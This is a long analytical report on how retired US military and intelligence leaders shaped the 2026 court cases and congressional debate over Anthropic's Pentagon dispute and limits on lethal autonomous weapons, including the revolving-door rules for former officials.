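Two groups of former national security officials did mention AI weapons in their briefs. The first filed in March and again in April, and it included several lawyers from earlier Republican administrations, such as John Bellinger and Peter Keisler. The Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) describes their argument that the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. They defended the company's right to hold "conscientious beliefs" about the dangers of its product. In the published summary, the signers mention the weapons only as the reason for the dispute and take no view on whether the company was right about them.

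On October 20, after Anthropic had lost in the D.C. Circuit, the second group urged the court to reconsider. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reported that the 17 signers included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. Hegseth had dismissed Rice from a Pentagon advisory board the year before. The signers described themselves as bipartisan and said they had served under presidents of both parties.

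Most of their 26-page brief also concerns procedure and free speech. But they argued that a lawful process would have made the Pentagon consider the risks of the two things Anthropic refused to provide. They wrote that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have the power to conduct mass domestic surveillance or how it could do so lawfully. They also wrote that it had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with an American commitment that military AI will comply with international law, probably the political declaration on military AI that the State Department launched in 2023.

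The signers made a modest claim, that the Pentagon had not explained itself. They did not write that autonomous weapons are illegal or, as Amodei had, that Claude is too unreliable to control one. Pentagon lawyers could answer that Directive 3000.09 already requires legal reviews of such weapons, and that "any lawful use" excludes unlawful uses by definition. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, had said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But if that is the policy, the Pentagon gave up a useful supplier to keep an option it says it doesn't use.

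The October brief also came too late to influence the judges who had decided the case. The signers wanted to persuade the full court to rehear it, and they cited the weapons as another factor that officials had failed to weigh.

### Who organised the briefs, and who paid

The docket lists the lawyers for the former service secretaries and officers, and for the first group of former officials, but not who recruited the signers. Vincent's account of the October brief doesn't identify an organiser either. The public therefore can't tell whether the signers approached the lawyers or someone with an interest in the case approached the signers.

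The appeals courts' rule on authorship and funding gives a little assurance that Anthropic did not secretly pay for a brief, because someone would have had to make a false statement to a court. But the rule makes an exception for the signers' own lawyers, so a law firm can donate its time, or a non-profit group can use its staff and its donors' money, without disclosing where the money originally came from.

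The court also asks for a corporate disclosure statement, which identifies the owners of companies and other organisations. Anthropic had to report that Amazon's cloud business and Google each owned at least 10 percent of it. For the former secretaries and officers, the March docket entry reads "Not Applicable to this Party". An officer could therefore own shares in Google or advise one of Anthropic's rivals without disclosing it in the brief. The signers may have had no such interests, but judges had no way to check.

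### Who backed the Pentagon

No former military or intelligence leader appears on the D.C. Circuit's docket in support of the Pentagon. The only brief on that side before the September ruling came from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) summarises the brief's argument that private companies should not be able to dictate the terms of war to the government.

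The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, also made it easy for the Pentagon's supporters to file briefs. Lin's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026) let outsiders file without asking permission and set a March 17 deadline for those opposing Anthropic. None of the briefs that Lima-Strong and Hendrix described a week later supported the Pentagon.

Many retired officers probably dislike the idea of a supplier such as Anthropic setting conditions on the use of its product in war, and Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, had long argued that critics of autonomous weapons would cause American deaths. But officers who thought so had little reason to go to court. The Justice Department was already making the argument, and a retired general can agree that suppliers should have no veto without wanting to defend Hegseth's posts. In the landmine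 debate of the 1990s, by contrast, the generals on each side had a policy they were happy to defend.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic needed two lawsuits. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over challenges under the newer law.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law in dispute | A 2010 law on defence technology, plus Trump's and Hegseth's public orders | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
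| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Next step | The government appealed the March order, and the parties put that appeal on hold | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

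Lin found that Amodei's public statements about AI safety were protected speech, although he made them during a contract dispute. The government did not deny that its measures would scare other companies into silence. Lin also found that the speech had motivated the punishment, citing Hegseth's complaint about a "master class in arrogance" and the memo's references to the press.

The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin was not convinced. The two limits had been in place for years without alarming anyone, and no official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The measures came the day after Amodei's statement. She also noted that officials had kept talking to Anthropic about using Mythos, its newer model, which made little sense if they thought the company was a saboteur.

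The designation also failed under the law Hegseth had cited. He had to find that no milder measure would work, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The law did not let him bar Anthropic from other agencies or cut it off from every defence contractor. The government admitted some procedural errors. Lin rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and the claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

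Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end a judge's review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is real, but Lin had left the Pentagon the obvious remedy of no longer buying from Anthropic.

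The D.C. Circuit's judges were more worried about interfering in a war. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict. At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao, like Katsas a Trump appointee, called it "a fundamental black box".

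Katsas wrote the September opinion, concluding that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 law and the Constitution because weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The Pentagon had likewise told the court that Hegseth acted within his discretion, and that he had not retaliated, according to *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

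The difference between the two laws explains part of the split, since a law about "any person" covers an American company more easily than one about "an adversary". Still, both courts considered whether Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its speech, and they reached opposite conclusions about the same posts and memo. A judge who starts from deference to the military will see an official weighing a risk. Lin looked first at the order of events and concluded that the justification was added after the punishment, an account that fits the dates better.

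Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the D.C. Circuit panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. Rehearings en banc, meaning before all of a court's judges, are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought one likely here, noting three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. In the meantime the designation under the 2018 law stands, and in September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

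### Whether the judges used the officers' brief

There is little sign that the officers influenced the courts. Lin quoted trade associations and AI employees, not the officers, when she described the harm to public debate and to other companies in August. In her March order she wrote that "numerous" outside briefs had described harm to the public interest, and the officers' may have been among them. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 names the officers' brief only in a list of the filings the judges had received. The Clearinghouse's summary of the September opinion mentions no outside brief.

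Lin would very probably have ruled the same way without the officers' brief. Her conclusion resembles their charge of "retribution", but in its own court papers Anthropic had also accused the Pentagon of retaliating, and her evidence came from the government's records.

The retired leaders who signed the 2026 briefs had much less effect than the retired officers in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, who wrote about the armed forces' own recruitment. The 2026 signers wrote mainly about the limits of a cabinet secretary's powers. They did have special knowledge of readiness, but the serving secretary contradicted them on it, and the D.C. Circuit was unwilling to overrule him during a war.

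Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons. Lin protected a supplier's right to refuse without punishment, but the Pentagon can still turn to a supplier that agrees. That right would limit the Pentagon considerably if every capable AI company used it, but Hegseth told Amodei in February that the other companies had not raised the subject.

### Kelly v. Hegseth and the risk of speaking

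Retired officers had a second reason to watch Hegseth's treatment of his critics in 2026. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and retired Navy captain, had said publicly that service members should refuse illegal orders. The Pentagon tried to discipline him for it, arguing that he was still subject to military law. Kelly sued in January, and Judge Richard Leon of the federal trial court in Washington temporarily blocked the punishment.

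Former leaders had supported Kelly in the trial court with Vet Voice Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Officers* (2026). When Hegseth appealed, 72 of them signed the foundation's *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Officers* (2026), dated April 28. Ten were former or acting service secretaries and 62 retired generals and admirals. Hayden and Allen signed, as did Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, and Sean O'Keefe, Navy secretary under George H. W. Bush.

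Two non-profit legal groups, the Protect Democracy Project and the States United Democracy Center, represented the signers of this brief, and the Vet Voice Foundation, a veterans' organisation, signed with them. A sister group of Protect Democracy had represented Hayden and others in the 2025 brief about troops in Los Angeles. The signers of the Kelly brief declared that nobody else had given money for it, but they did not disclose in it who funds the two groups whose lawyers wrote it.

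They argued that Kelly had stated the law correctly. Since the Nuremberg trials, following a plainly illegal order has been no defence for a soldier, and troops must refuse such orders under the Pentagon's own manual. They quoted a court filing in which Pam Bondi had written much the same thing before she became Trump's attorney general. They accepted that military necessity can justify limits on what serving troops say, but argued that those limits did not apply to a retired officer speaking about public policy.

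The signers also said they knew of "many fellow veterans" who wanted to join public debates but were staying silent because they feared "official reprisal". They expected Hegseth to look on their own brief with disfavour. Nobody can count the veterans who stayed silent, because people who are afraid to speak seldom identify themselves. The 72 who did sign show that many former commanders were still willing to take the risk. But threats to retired officers' pensions can distort the debate without silencing everyone, because officers who criticise the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons might face them and those who praise the plans do not.

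The Pentagon's position has some basis in law, because the armed forces can recall retired regular officers to duty and Congress has kept them under military justice. A government could reasonably worry about a retired general who urged troops to disobey lawful orders, but Kelly's statement concerned illegal orders, and he was also a sitting senator whose job includes overseeing the military.

The D.C. Circuit scheduled argument in the appeal for May 7, 2026, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled. A decision for Hegseth would let the Pentagon discipline retired officers for what they say about its policies, including those on AI. A decision for Kelly would give them firmer protection, though the judges could base it on his position as a senator and leave the question open for the other 62 retired officers.

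## Letters and testimony to Congress on autonomous weapons

Judges could decide whether Hegseth had punished Anthropic unlawfully, but only Congress could put a limit on autonomous weapons into law. On March 5, 2026, four days before Anthropic sued, 35 people, including eight retired generals and admirals, asked the senior members of the House and Senate armed services committees for such a law. In June the Senate committee approved a draft that contained some limits, although most of the wording came from senators and earlier Pentagon policy. Congress had not passed it by early December.

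### What the March signers wanted

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) gives the full text of the letter. The signers wanted Congress to set rules for using AI in domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, decide who would oversee them, and reserve supply-chain risk designations for foreign threats. They called Anthropic's designation "threatened", although Hegseth had signed it two days earlier.

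The signatories offered no draft wording, but they described Anthropic's two limits as mainstream positions and wrote that Congress should be "hardening" the existing protections into law. The retired officers who backed Anthropic in court apparently avoided the subject of autonomous weapons. Michael Hayden signed both documents, so he endorsed a legal limit as well as the company's right to refuse.

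Some of the signers' arguments were weak. They wrote that a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons is "consistent with the laws of armed conflict", which is true, but a rule allowing such weapons under strict conditions could also be consistent with them. They also claimed support from the Pentagon's policies, although Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon choose its own targets if senior officials have approved it.

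The retired leaders' best argument was that the limits "should be the responsibility of Congress" and not the outcome of a contract dispute. The Pentagon's strongest complaint against Anthropic was that a software company should not be setting rules for war. A law would have met that complaint while keeping the limits.

### The 35 signers

| Kind of signer | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retired generals and admirals | 8 | Michael Hayden, William Owens, Mark Montgomery |
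| Former service secretaries | 3 | Richard Danzig and Carlos Del Toro (Navy), F. Whitten Peters (Air Force) |
| Other former defence and security officials | 5 | Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army |
| Former members of Congress | 1 | Chris Stewart of Utah |
| People from think tanks, campaign groups, universities, business and a trade union | 18 | Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard |

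The signers did not disclose who had recruited them. Two of them run groups that could have brought in the officers, though there is no public evidence that either group did. Ian Bassin heads Protect Democracy, which has represented retired officers in court. Carson heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that published another letter to the same committees in June.

The officers' names mainly helped counter the charge that limits on weapons are a cause for people who dislike the military. A Republican committee chairman can ignore Public Citizen or the president of a teachers' union more easily than Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or Montgomery, who works at the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The civilians also came from both left and right.

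The March signers made little use of the officers' military knowledge. The generals who wrote to Clinton in 1996 argued that troops could fight without landmines. The March signers devoted most of their argument to business confidence, the AI race with rivals and the First Amendment. They said nothing about how a crew uses an autonomous weapon or how one might fail. The officers' experience also varied in relevance. Donald Guter had been the Navy's top lawyer, useful background for a law on weapons, but Donald Arthur had been its surgeon general. Only eight of the 35 signers were officers, so the committees probably read the letter as a coalition's appeal and not as military advice.

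### Shanahan on language models

Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan did not sign the March letter, but he had already made the technical argument it lacked. In a LinkedIn post on February 26, the day Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, he wrote that no large language model "in its current form" should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". Marcus reprinted the comments with Shanahan's permission in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

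O'Brien (2026), in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*, reported that Shanahan also called the company's two limits "reasonable" and thought language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings". In 2025 he had warned against relying on such models for nuclear analysis, calling them "brittle, skewed, and opaque". He presumably had the same weaknesses in mind here, and they are more dangerous in a weapon that acts alone.

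A language model produces its answers from patterns in its training data. It is brittle if a small change in the input, such as a garbled radio message or an unusual paint scheme on a truck, changes the answer in a way nobody predicted. It is skewed if its training data covered some places and kinds of vehicle far better than others. It is opaque because engineers can't reliably trace why it gave a particular answer, so after a wrong strike they may not know whether they have fixed the fault. An officer who reviews the model's recommendations will catch some of these errors, but a fully autonomous weapon acts without that review.

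Jack Shanahan ran Project Maven and then the Pentagon's AI centre. He wrote that people could reasonably expect him to take the Pentagon's side, but that he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he had had for Google when it pulled out of Maven in 2018. Because he had been on the Pentagon's side of that earlier dispute, his defence of a supplier's limits was more persuasive than a lifelong critic's, and harder for officials to dismiss. But he had left the Pentagon in 2020, so he may not have known how well Claude was performing in classified work.

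His claim was also limited to language models. A drone that searches a set area for one type of tank can use much simpler image-recognition software, so a general could agree with him and still want thousands of such drones. The words "in its current form" leave open the use of better models. Models have improved quickly since February, but showing that one was ready for use in autonomous weapons would require tests against jamming, decoys and bad data.

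Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote the same day that the military did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". His statement was not legally binding, and if it was true, the Pentagon and Anthropic differed only over whether Anthropic could hold the Pentagon to it in a contract.

### The June letter

On June 3, the day before the House committee began work on the 2027 NDAA, three people sent the same committees a much more specific request. Two were former Pentagon officials, but neither was a retired officer. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*, Carson had also been the Army's general counsel, and Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, had directed AI policy at the Pentagon. The third, Brendan Steinhauser, runs the Alliance for Secure AI.

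In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the three signers based their appeal to Congress on a speech that Vice President J.D. Vance, a Republican, had given at the Air Force Academy the week before. Vance had said that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", and the signers asked Congress to write that principle into law. At a minimum, they wrote, a human operator must decide to approve and engage each target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", rather than "rubber-stamping" a machine's recommendations.

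This rule is much stricter than the human judgment standard in Directive 3000.09. If an operator watches a loitering munition's video and picks out one tank, the rule allows the strike. If the operator draws a box on a map and the drone picks the tank, the rule seems to forbid the strike, even if a person has an abort button, because that person never approved the target. The rule could also forbid the first strike if the operator had only two seconds to look.

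The signers pointed out that the phrase in the directive is undefined and that officials could rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Two days later, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

The best objection to their rule is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. An army whose drones need approval for every target may then be unable to attack with them, while an enemy without the rule keeps shooting. Soldiers could die as a result, as Robert Work had warned for years. Deterrence could suffer too, because a rival that expects to disable most of a defender's drones by jamming them has less to fear from invading. The three signers wrote that their rule would not prevent the military from using AI or take away a commander's authority to fight as the mission demands, but they did not explain what a jammed drone should do.

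Supporters of the rule can answer that a drone without a communications link is the hardest to stop if it makes a mistake. Congress could also treat an attack on a crewless radar at sea differently from one on a truck in a town. The signers asked for one rule for all lethal force, which made the jamming objection harder to answer.

### What the Senate committee wrote

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense policy bill 18 to 9 on June 10, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Arms Control Today reported that the Republican majority accepted text on AI that largely follows a bill two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also reports the clause on surveillance.

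| Subject | What the Senate text would require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", and designs that give commanders "ultimate human responsibility" | "Appropriate" still has no definition, and nobody has to approve each target |
| Control during a mission | Human supervision, a way to intervene or stop, and manual control as a fail-safe | How much of this a weapon needs if it flies out of radio contact |
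| Records | Data on how the weapon selected its targets | Whether the public or Congress would see them |
| Review before use | The directive's senior reviews, plus set criteria for testing | Whether the Pentagon could still waive the reviews |
| Accidents | A central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | How much would remain classified |
| Nuclear weapons | No use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate | Use of AI to choose nuclear targets |
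| People in the United States | No use of the technology to monitor, track, profile or target them | Details that other Democratic bills spelled out |

The nuclear clause would strengthen current law, which contains only a statement of policy about human control. But the committee did not take up Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting, so planning software could still give a president a ranked list of strikes.

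The bill behind many of the seemingly strong clauses on control has large exceptions. Arms Control Today reported that the committee had used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the retired Navy captain whom Hegseth had tried to discipline. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require supervision and a way to stop the weapon only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A company could build a drone with no radio link and then argue that supervision is not appropriate to the design. If those words stay in the final law, it would allow most of the weapons that the June signers wanted to forbid.

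Kelly's bill had stricter testing rules. Before troops received a weapon that can attack without supervision, a team would have to try to jam and deceive it, and the Pentagon's chief weapons tester would then have to certify it. Significant software updates would require a new test. Operators could report problems without fear of reprisal. The bill also exempted defences against incoming threats if they were designed for human supervision, which answers the objection that limits on autonomy would disarm a ship's missile defences.

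The committee gave the testing office a central role too, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The office could then delay good weapons for lack of staff, or approve bad ones after a brief look.

### Where the wording came from

Kelly's bill contained the distinctive phrase "ultimate human responsibility" six days before the committee approved its text. This is the clearest case of a retired officer adding language about autonomous weapons to a draft law, but Kelly had never been an admiral, and he acted as a senator with a vote rather than as an outside adviser.

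Under the draft of Coons and Reed's bill published by the U.S. Senate (2026), human operators must be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and must keep a means for "human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that misbehave. Most of that wording comes from the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, but Coons and Reed added the human role that Danny Hillis had wanted. It is unclear whether that sentence remains in the committee's text.

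The March and June letters had no comparable visible effect on the bill. The March signers had proposed no wording. The June signers proposed a clear rule requiring approval of each target, but the committee kept the phrase they had criticised as undefined. Arms Control Today's account of the bill mentions neither letter. Staff may still have learned from the letters that a limit would have respectable support, but such influence is almost impossible to trace.

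*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) lists steps Congress had already taken on autonomous weapons. The 2024 National Defense Authorization Act required the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act added yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The 2026 act required written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives its reviews, with the reason and the expected duration. None of these requirements restricted a weapon, but because of them the committees' staff already knew the directive when people wrote to them in 2026.

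### The House clause on targeting software

The House committee's bill is shorter and gives the Pentagon more freedom. It would require a new policy on autonomous weapons within a year, including procedures to identify which commander or operator is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping an attack. Trump's June order set a much shorter deadline but gave less detail about what the policy should contain.

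The House went further than the current directive in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the Pentagon would also need guidelines for software that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That includes programs that draw up target lists or choose the weapon for each target. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change" and linked it to the use of AI to plan strikes on Iran.

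AI targeting software has military value. Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon in May, told the House committee that AI had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East "from weeks to hours". Commanders who can hit a missile launcher before it moves may save the people it was aimed at. But the slower process gave more people a chance to notice mistakes, such as a school on the target list.

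William Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, took a position between the two camps. He told the magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but he feared that needless controls would make the military miss opportunities and that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved. His second concern is a better argument against detailed statutes than the claim that any limit helps the enemy, because Congress seldom revisits technical rules quickly. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting the rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them. However, a Pentagon that opposed the rules could wait for them to expire.

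### The September hearing

On September 16, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but cannot write bills, took testimony on military AI. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was a retired general or admiral, or a former defence secretary or intelligence chief. Steven Feldstein of Carnegie had signed the March letter. Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston had worked on AI ethics for the Air Force as a lieutenant colonel.

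The commission's co-chairs, one from each party, asked for testimony on targeting software, gaps in the rules and what lawmakers could do about them. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses told Congress that day that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The June signers had made the same point about rubber-stamping, but a retired targeting commander could have told the members how long a proper check takes.

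The hearing took place three months after both committees had finished their drafts. It could still have helped members decide what to defend in the final negotiations, though a human rights commission has little say in those.

### Other reasons for Congress to act

Serving commanders urged caution in public while the committees were drafting. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May that troops "have to be very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. Senators who want to know what troops need usually listen to a serving commander before a retired one.

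Bradley did not ask for a law, and his position was less restrictive than that of the June signers. Sentinel Colorado reported that he could imagine AI choosing which targets to hit, provided humans were confident it would "deliver violence only where we intend it". The Senate text is closer to his view than to the signers', since it calls for control and testing but not for a person to approve every target. The similarity is weak evidence that he influenced the text, because the Pentagon's directive takes the same approach.

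Events probably mattered more than either group of officers. The strike on the school in Minab killed at least 168 people, according to *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby that wants limits on military AI. More than 160 members of Congress demanded answers. Investigators had not determined what part AI played. Arms Control Today attributed the wave of bills to unease over the Trump administration's changes to AI policy, while Bloomberg Law, in its headline, attributed it to fears raised by the Anthropic dispute.

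NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Kelly telling defence officials that AI companies had published safety frameworks but Congress had set no clear legal framework for lethal operations. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House committee, was confident that a human was already in the loop. Members who share his confidence will see less need for a statute, regardless of what retired officers write to them.

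Most of the stricter bills came from Democrats and stayed separate. In the Senate, Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety rules for semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons. In July, Don Beyer proposed the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House, which addresses command responsibility. The Senate committee that wrote the limits also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

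### The bill in December

The Senate failed to take up its bill on July 14, when a procedural motion that needed 60 votes got 50, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House had passed its version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported on December 3 that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, hoped to attach the NDAA to a package that would also keep the government open past December 11. He said the defence bill had come together well enough to pass. Members were still arguing about funding for the war with Iran, and nobody had published the final text. Negotiators could keep the Senate's limits, adopt the House's instruction to write a new policy,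 or drop both. If they drop both, the Democrats who wrote most of these proposals could try again from January, when their party will control the House.

Retired officers have a more personal interest in section 539E of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which is listed in the bill's contents as "Inapplicability to retired members of punitive articles affecting political speech". If the text does what its heading suggests, it would protect them from the kind of punishment that Hegseth tried to impose on Kelly, and make it safer for them to criticise the Pentagon's plans for AI weapons.

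## Former leaders in AI and weapons companies

The retired officers who asked Congress to limit autonomous weapons wanted it to regulate an industry that employs many of their former colleagues. Former military and intelligence leaders sit on the boards of AI companies, advise drone makers and work for funds that invest in both. Such a job is a reason to ask how someone formed their opinion, though it doesn't prove that a company paid for it.

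### How many take these jobs

The movement of people between government and its suppliers is usually called the revolving door. The most quoted count comes from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. In *March of the Four-Stars*, Hartung and Fisher (2023) looked at the 32 generals and admirals who retired with four stars, the highest rank in peacetime, between June 2018 and July 2023. At least 26 had gone to work for the arms industry as directors, advisers, executives, consultants, lobbyists or investors.

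Fifteen of the officers joined small or medium-sized contractors as directors or advisers, while five or six joined one of the ten largest. A famous general probably helps a start-up more than Lockheed Martin, because the start-up has fewer contacts in the Pentagon.

*Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), from Congress's auditor, the GAO, covers a much larger group. It matched personnel records with tax data and found 1,718 former senior and procurement officials working for 14 large contractors in 2019. Only 75 of them, about 4 percent, were generals or admirals. Most people who move from government to the defense industry are middle-ranking procurement officials, though most four-star officers also make that move.

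Neither count covers AI well. None of the 14 contractors was an AI company, and one of them was FedEx. The newer figures are patchier and use different definitions, so nobody can add them together:

| Who counted | What they found |
|---|---|
| The Watson Institute at Brown University, in 2024 | At least 50 former defence officials in venture capital and private equity |
| The socialist magazine Jacobin, in *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?* | More than a dozen former defence officials hired by OpenAI |
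| The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as reported in Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years* | 21 former members of Congress and 10 senior aides, some now at Palantir and Anduril |
| Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* | Half of the people newly appointed to the Defense Policy Board |

People also move from AI companies into the Pentagon. Toh and Ayoub (2026) noted in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that Michael Obadal, a former senior director at the drone maker Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in 2025. He promised to stay out of most matters affecting Anduril and to forfeit his remaining stock. The same year, the Army commissioned four technology executives, including one from OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve.

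The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that investors had already put more than $14.6 billion into American defence technology companies that year, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025.

### What the cooling-off rules forbid

A retired general can usually join an AI company at once. The main exception is for people who made certain decisions about a company's contracts or payments worth more than $10 million. They can't take pay from that company for a year, although they may work for a division that makes something different. Some officials also need a written opinion from a Pentagon ethics lawyer before they accept pay from a contractor.

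Most of the other rules limit whom the general may contact. He can never represent the company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that he worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under his responsibility in his last year of service. For one year, he can't try to influence his old agency on the company's behalf at all. The 2018 lobbying law also covers background work, such as research to prepare for a lobbying meeting.

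None of this stops him from sitting on the board, explaining to engineers how a command post works, or telling voters and Congress that the country needs more autonomous weapons. The rules protect individual contracts from favouritism, but they hardly limit the public argument over what these weapons should be allowed to do, where former leaders try to shape norms.

Dan Driscoll's job at OpenAI shows how much the rules allow former officials to do. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reported in November that he had joined the company after clashing with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. As the Army's civilian head, he had pushed for cheap drones and commercial software. OpenAI announced that he would be a senior counselor, working with American allies and helping its staff understand what national security institutions need.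 The lobbying law should cover someone so senior, but he could do both tasks without lobbying the Pentagon.

The rules are also hard to enforce. No law requires the Pentagon to track where its officials work after they leave. Ten contractors told GAO they employed 816 former officials, but GAO found 1,149 when it matched records itself. The Pentagon's inspector general doesn't count violations, and GAO found only a handful on record over a decade, which could mean that violations are rare or that few people look for them. Ethics officials told GAO that most large contractors take the rules seriously. But POGO's *New Report Exposes Path of Top Pentagon Officials to Pentagon Contractors* describes the Pentagon's database of its ethics opinions as incomplete and secret.

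In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen the law on lobbying by retired officers. *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster* (Kapper, 2026) reported that the change would end the one-year lobbying limit for one- and two-star officers. Three- and four-star officers would keep their two-year limit, but only for the department or agency they had just left. An Air Force general could then lobby the Army's drone buyers as soon as he retired. The change would also end the ban on background lobbying work.

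The Pentagon argued that the law hurts recruitment and deprives the department of former officials' expertise. It also called the ban on background work difficult to enforce, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute called this a "cop-out", because consulting behind the scenes is a well-known way around cooling-off periods. The ban is hard to enforce because nobody can easily see what a consultant tells a client, but that is a better argument for making former officials report their clients than for dropping the ban. A similar request failed in 2020, and it is unclear whether the final 2027 defence bill will include this one.

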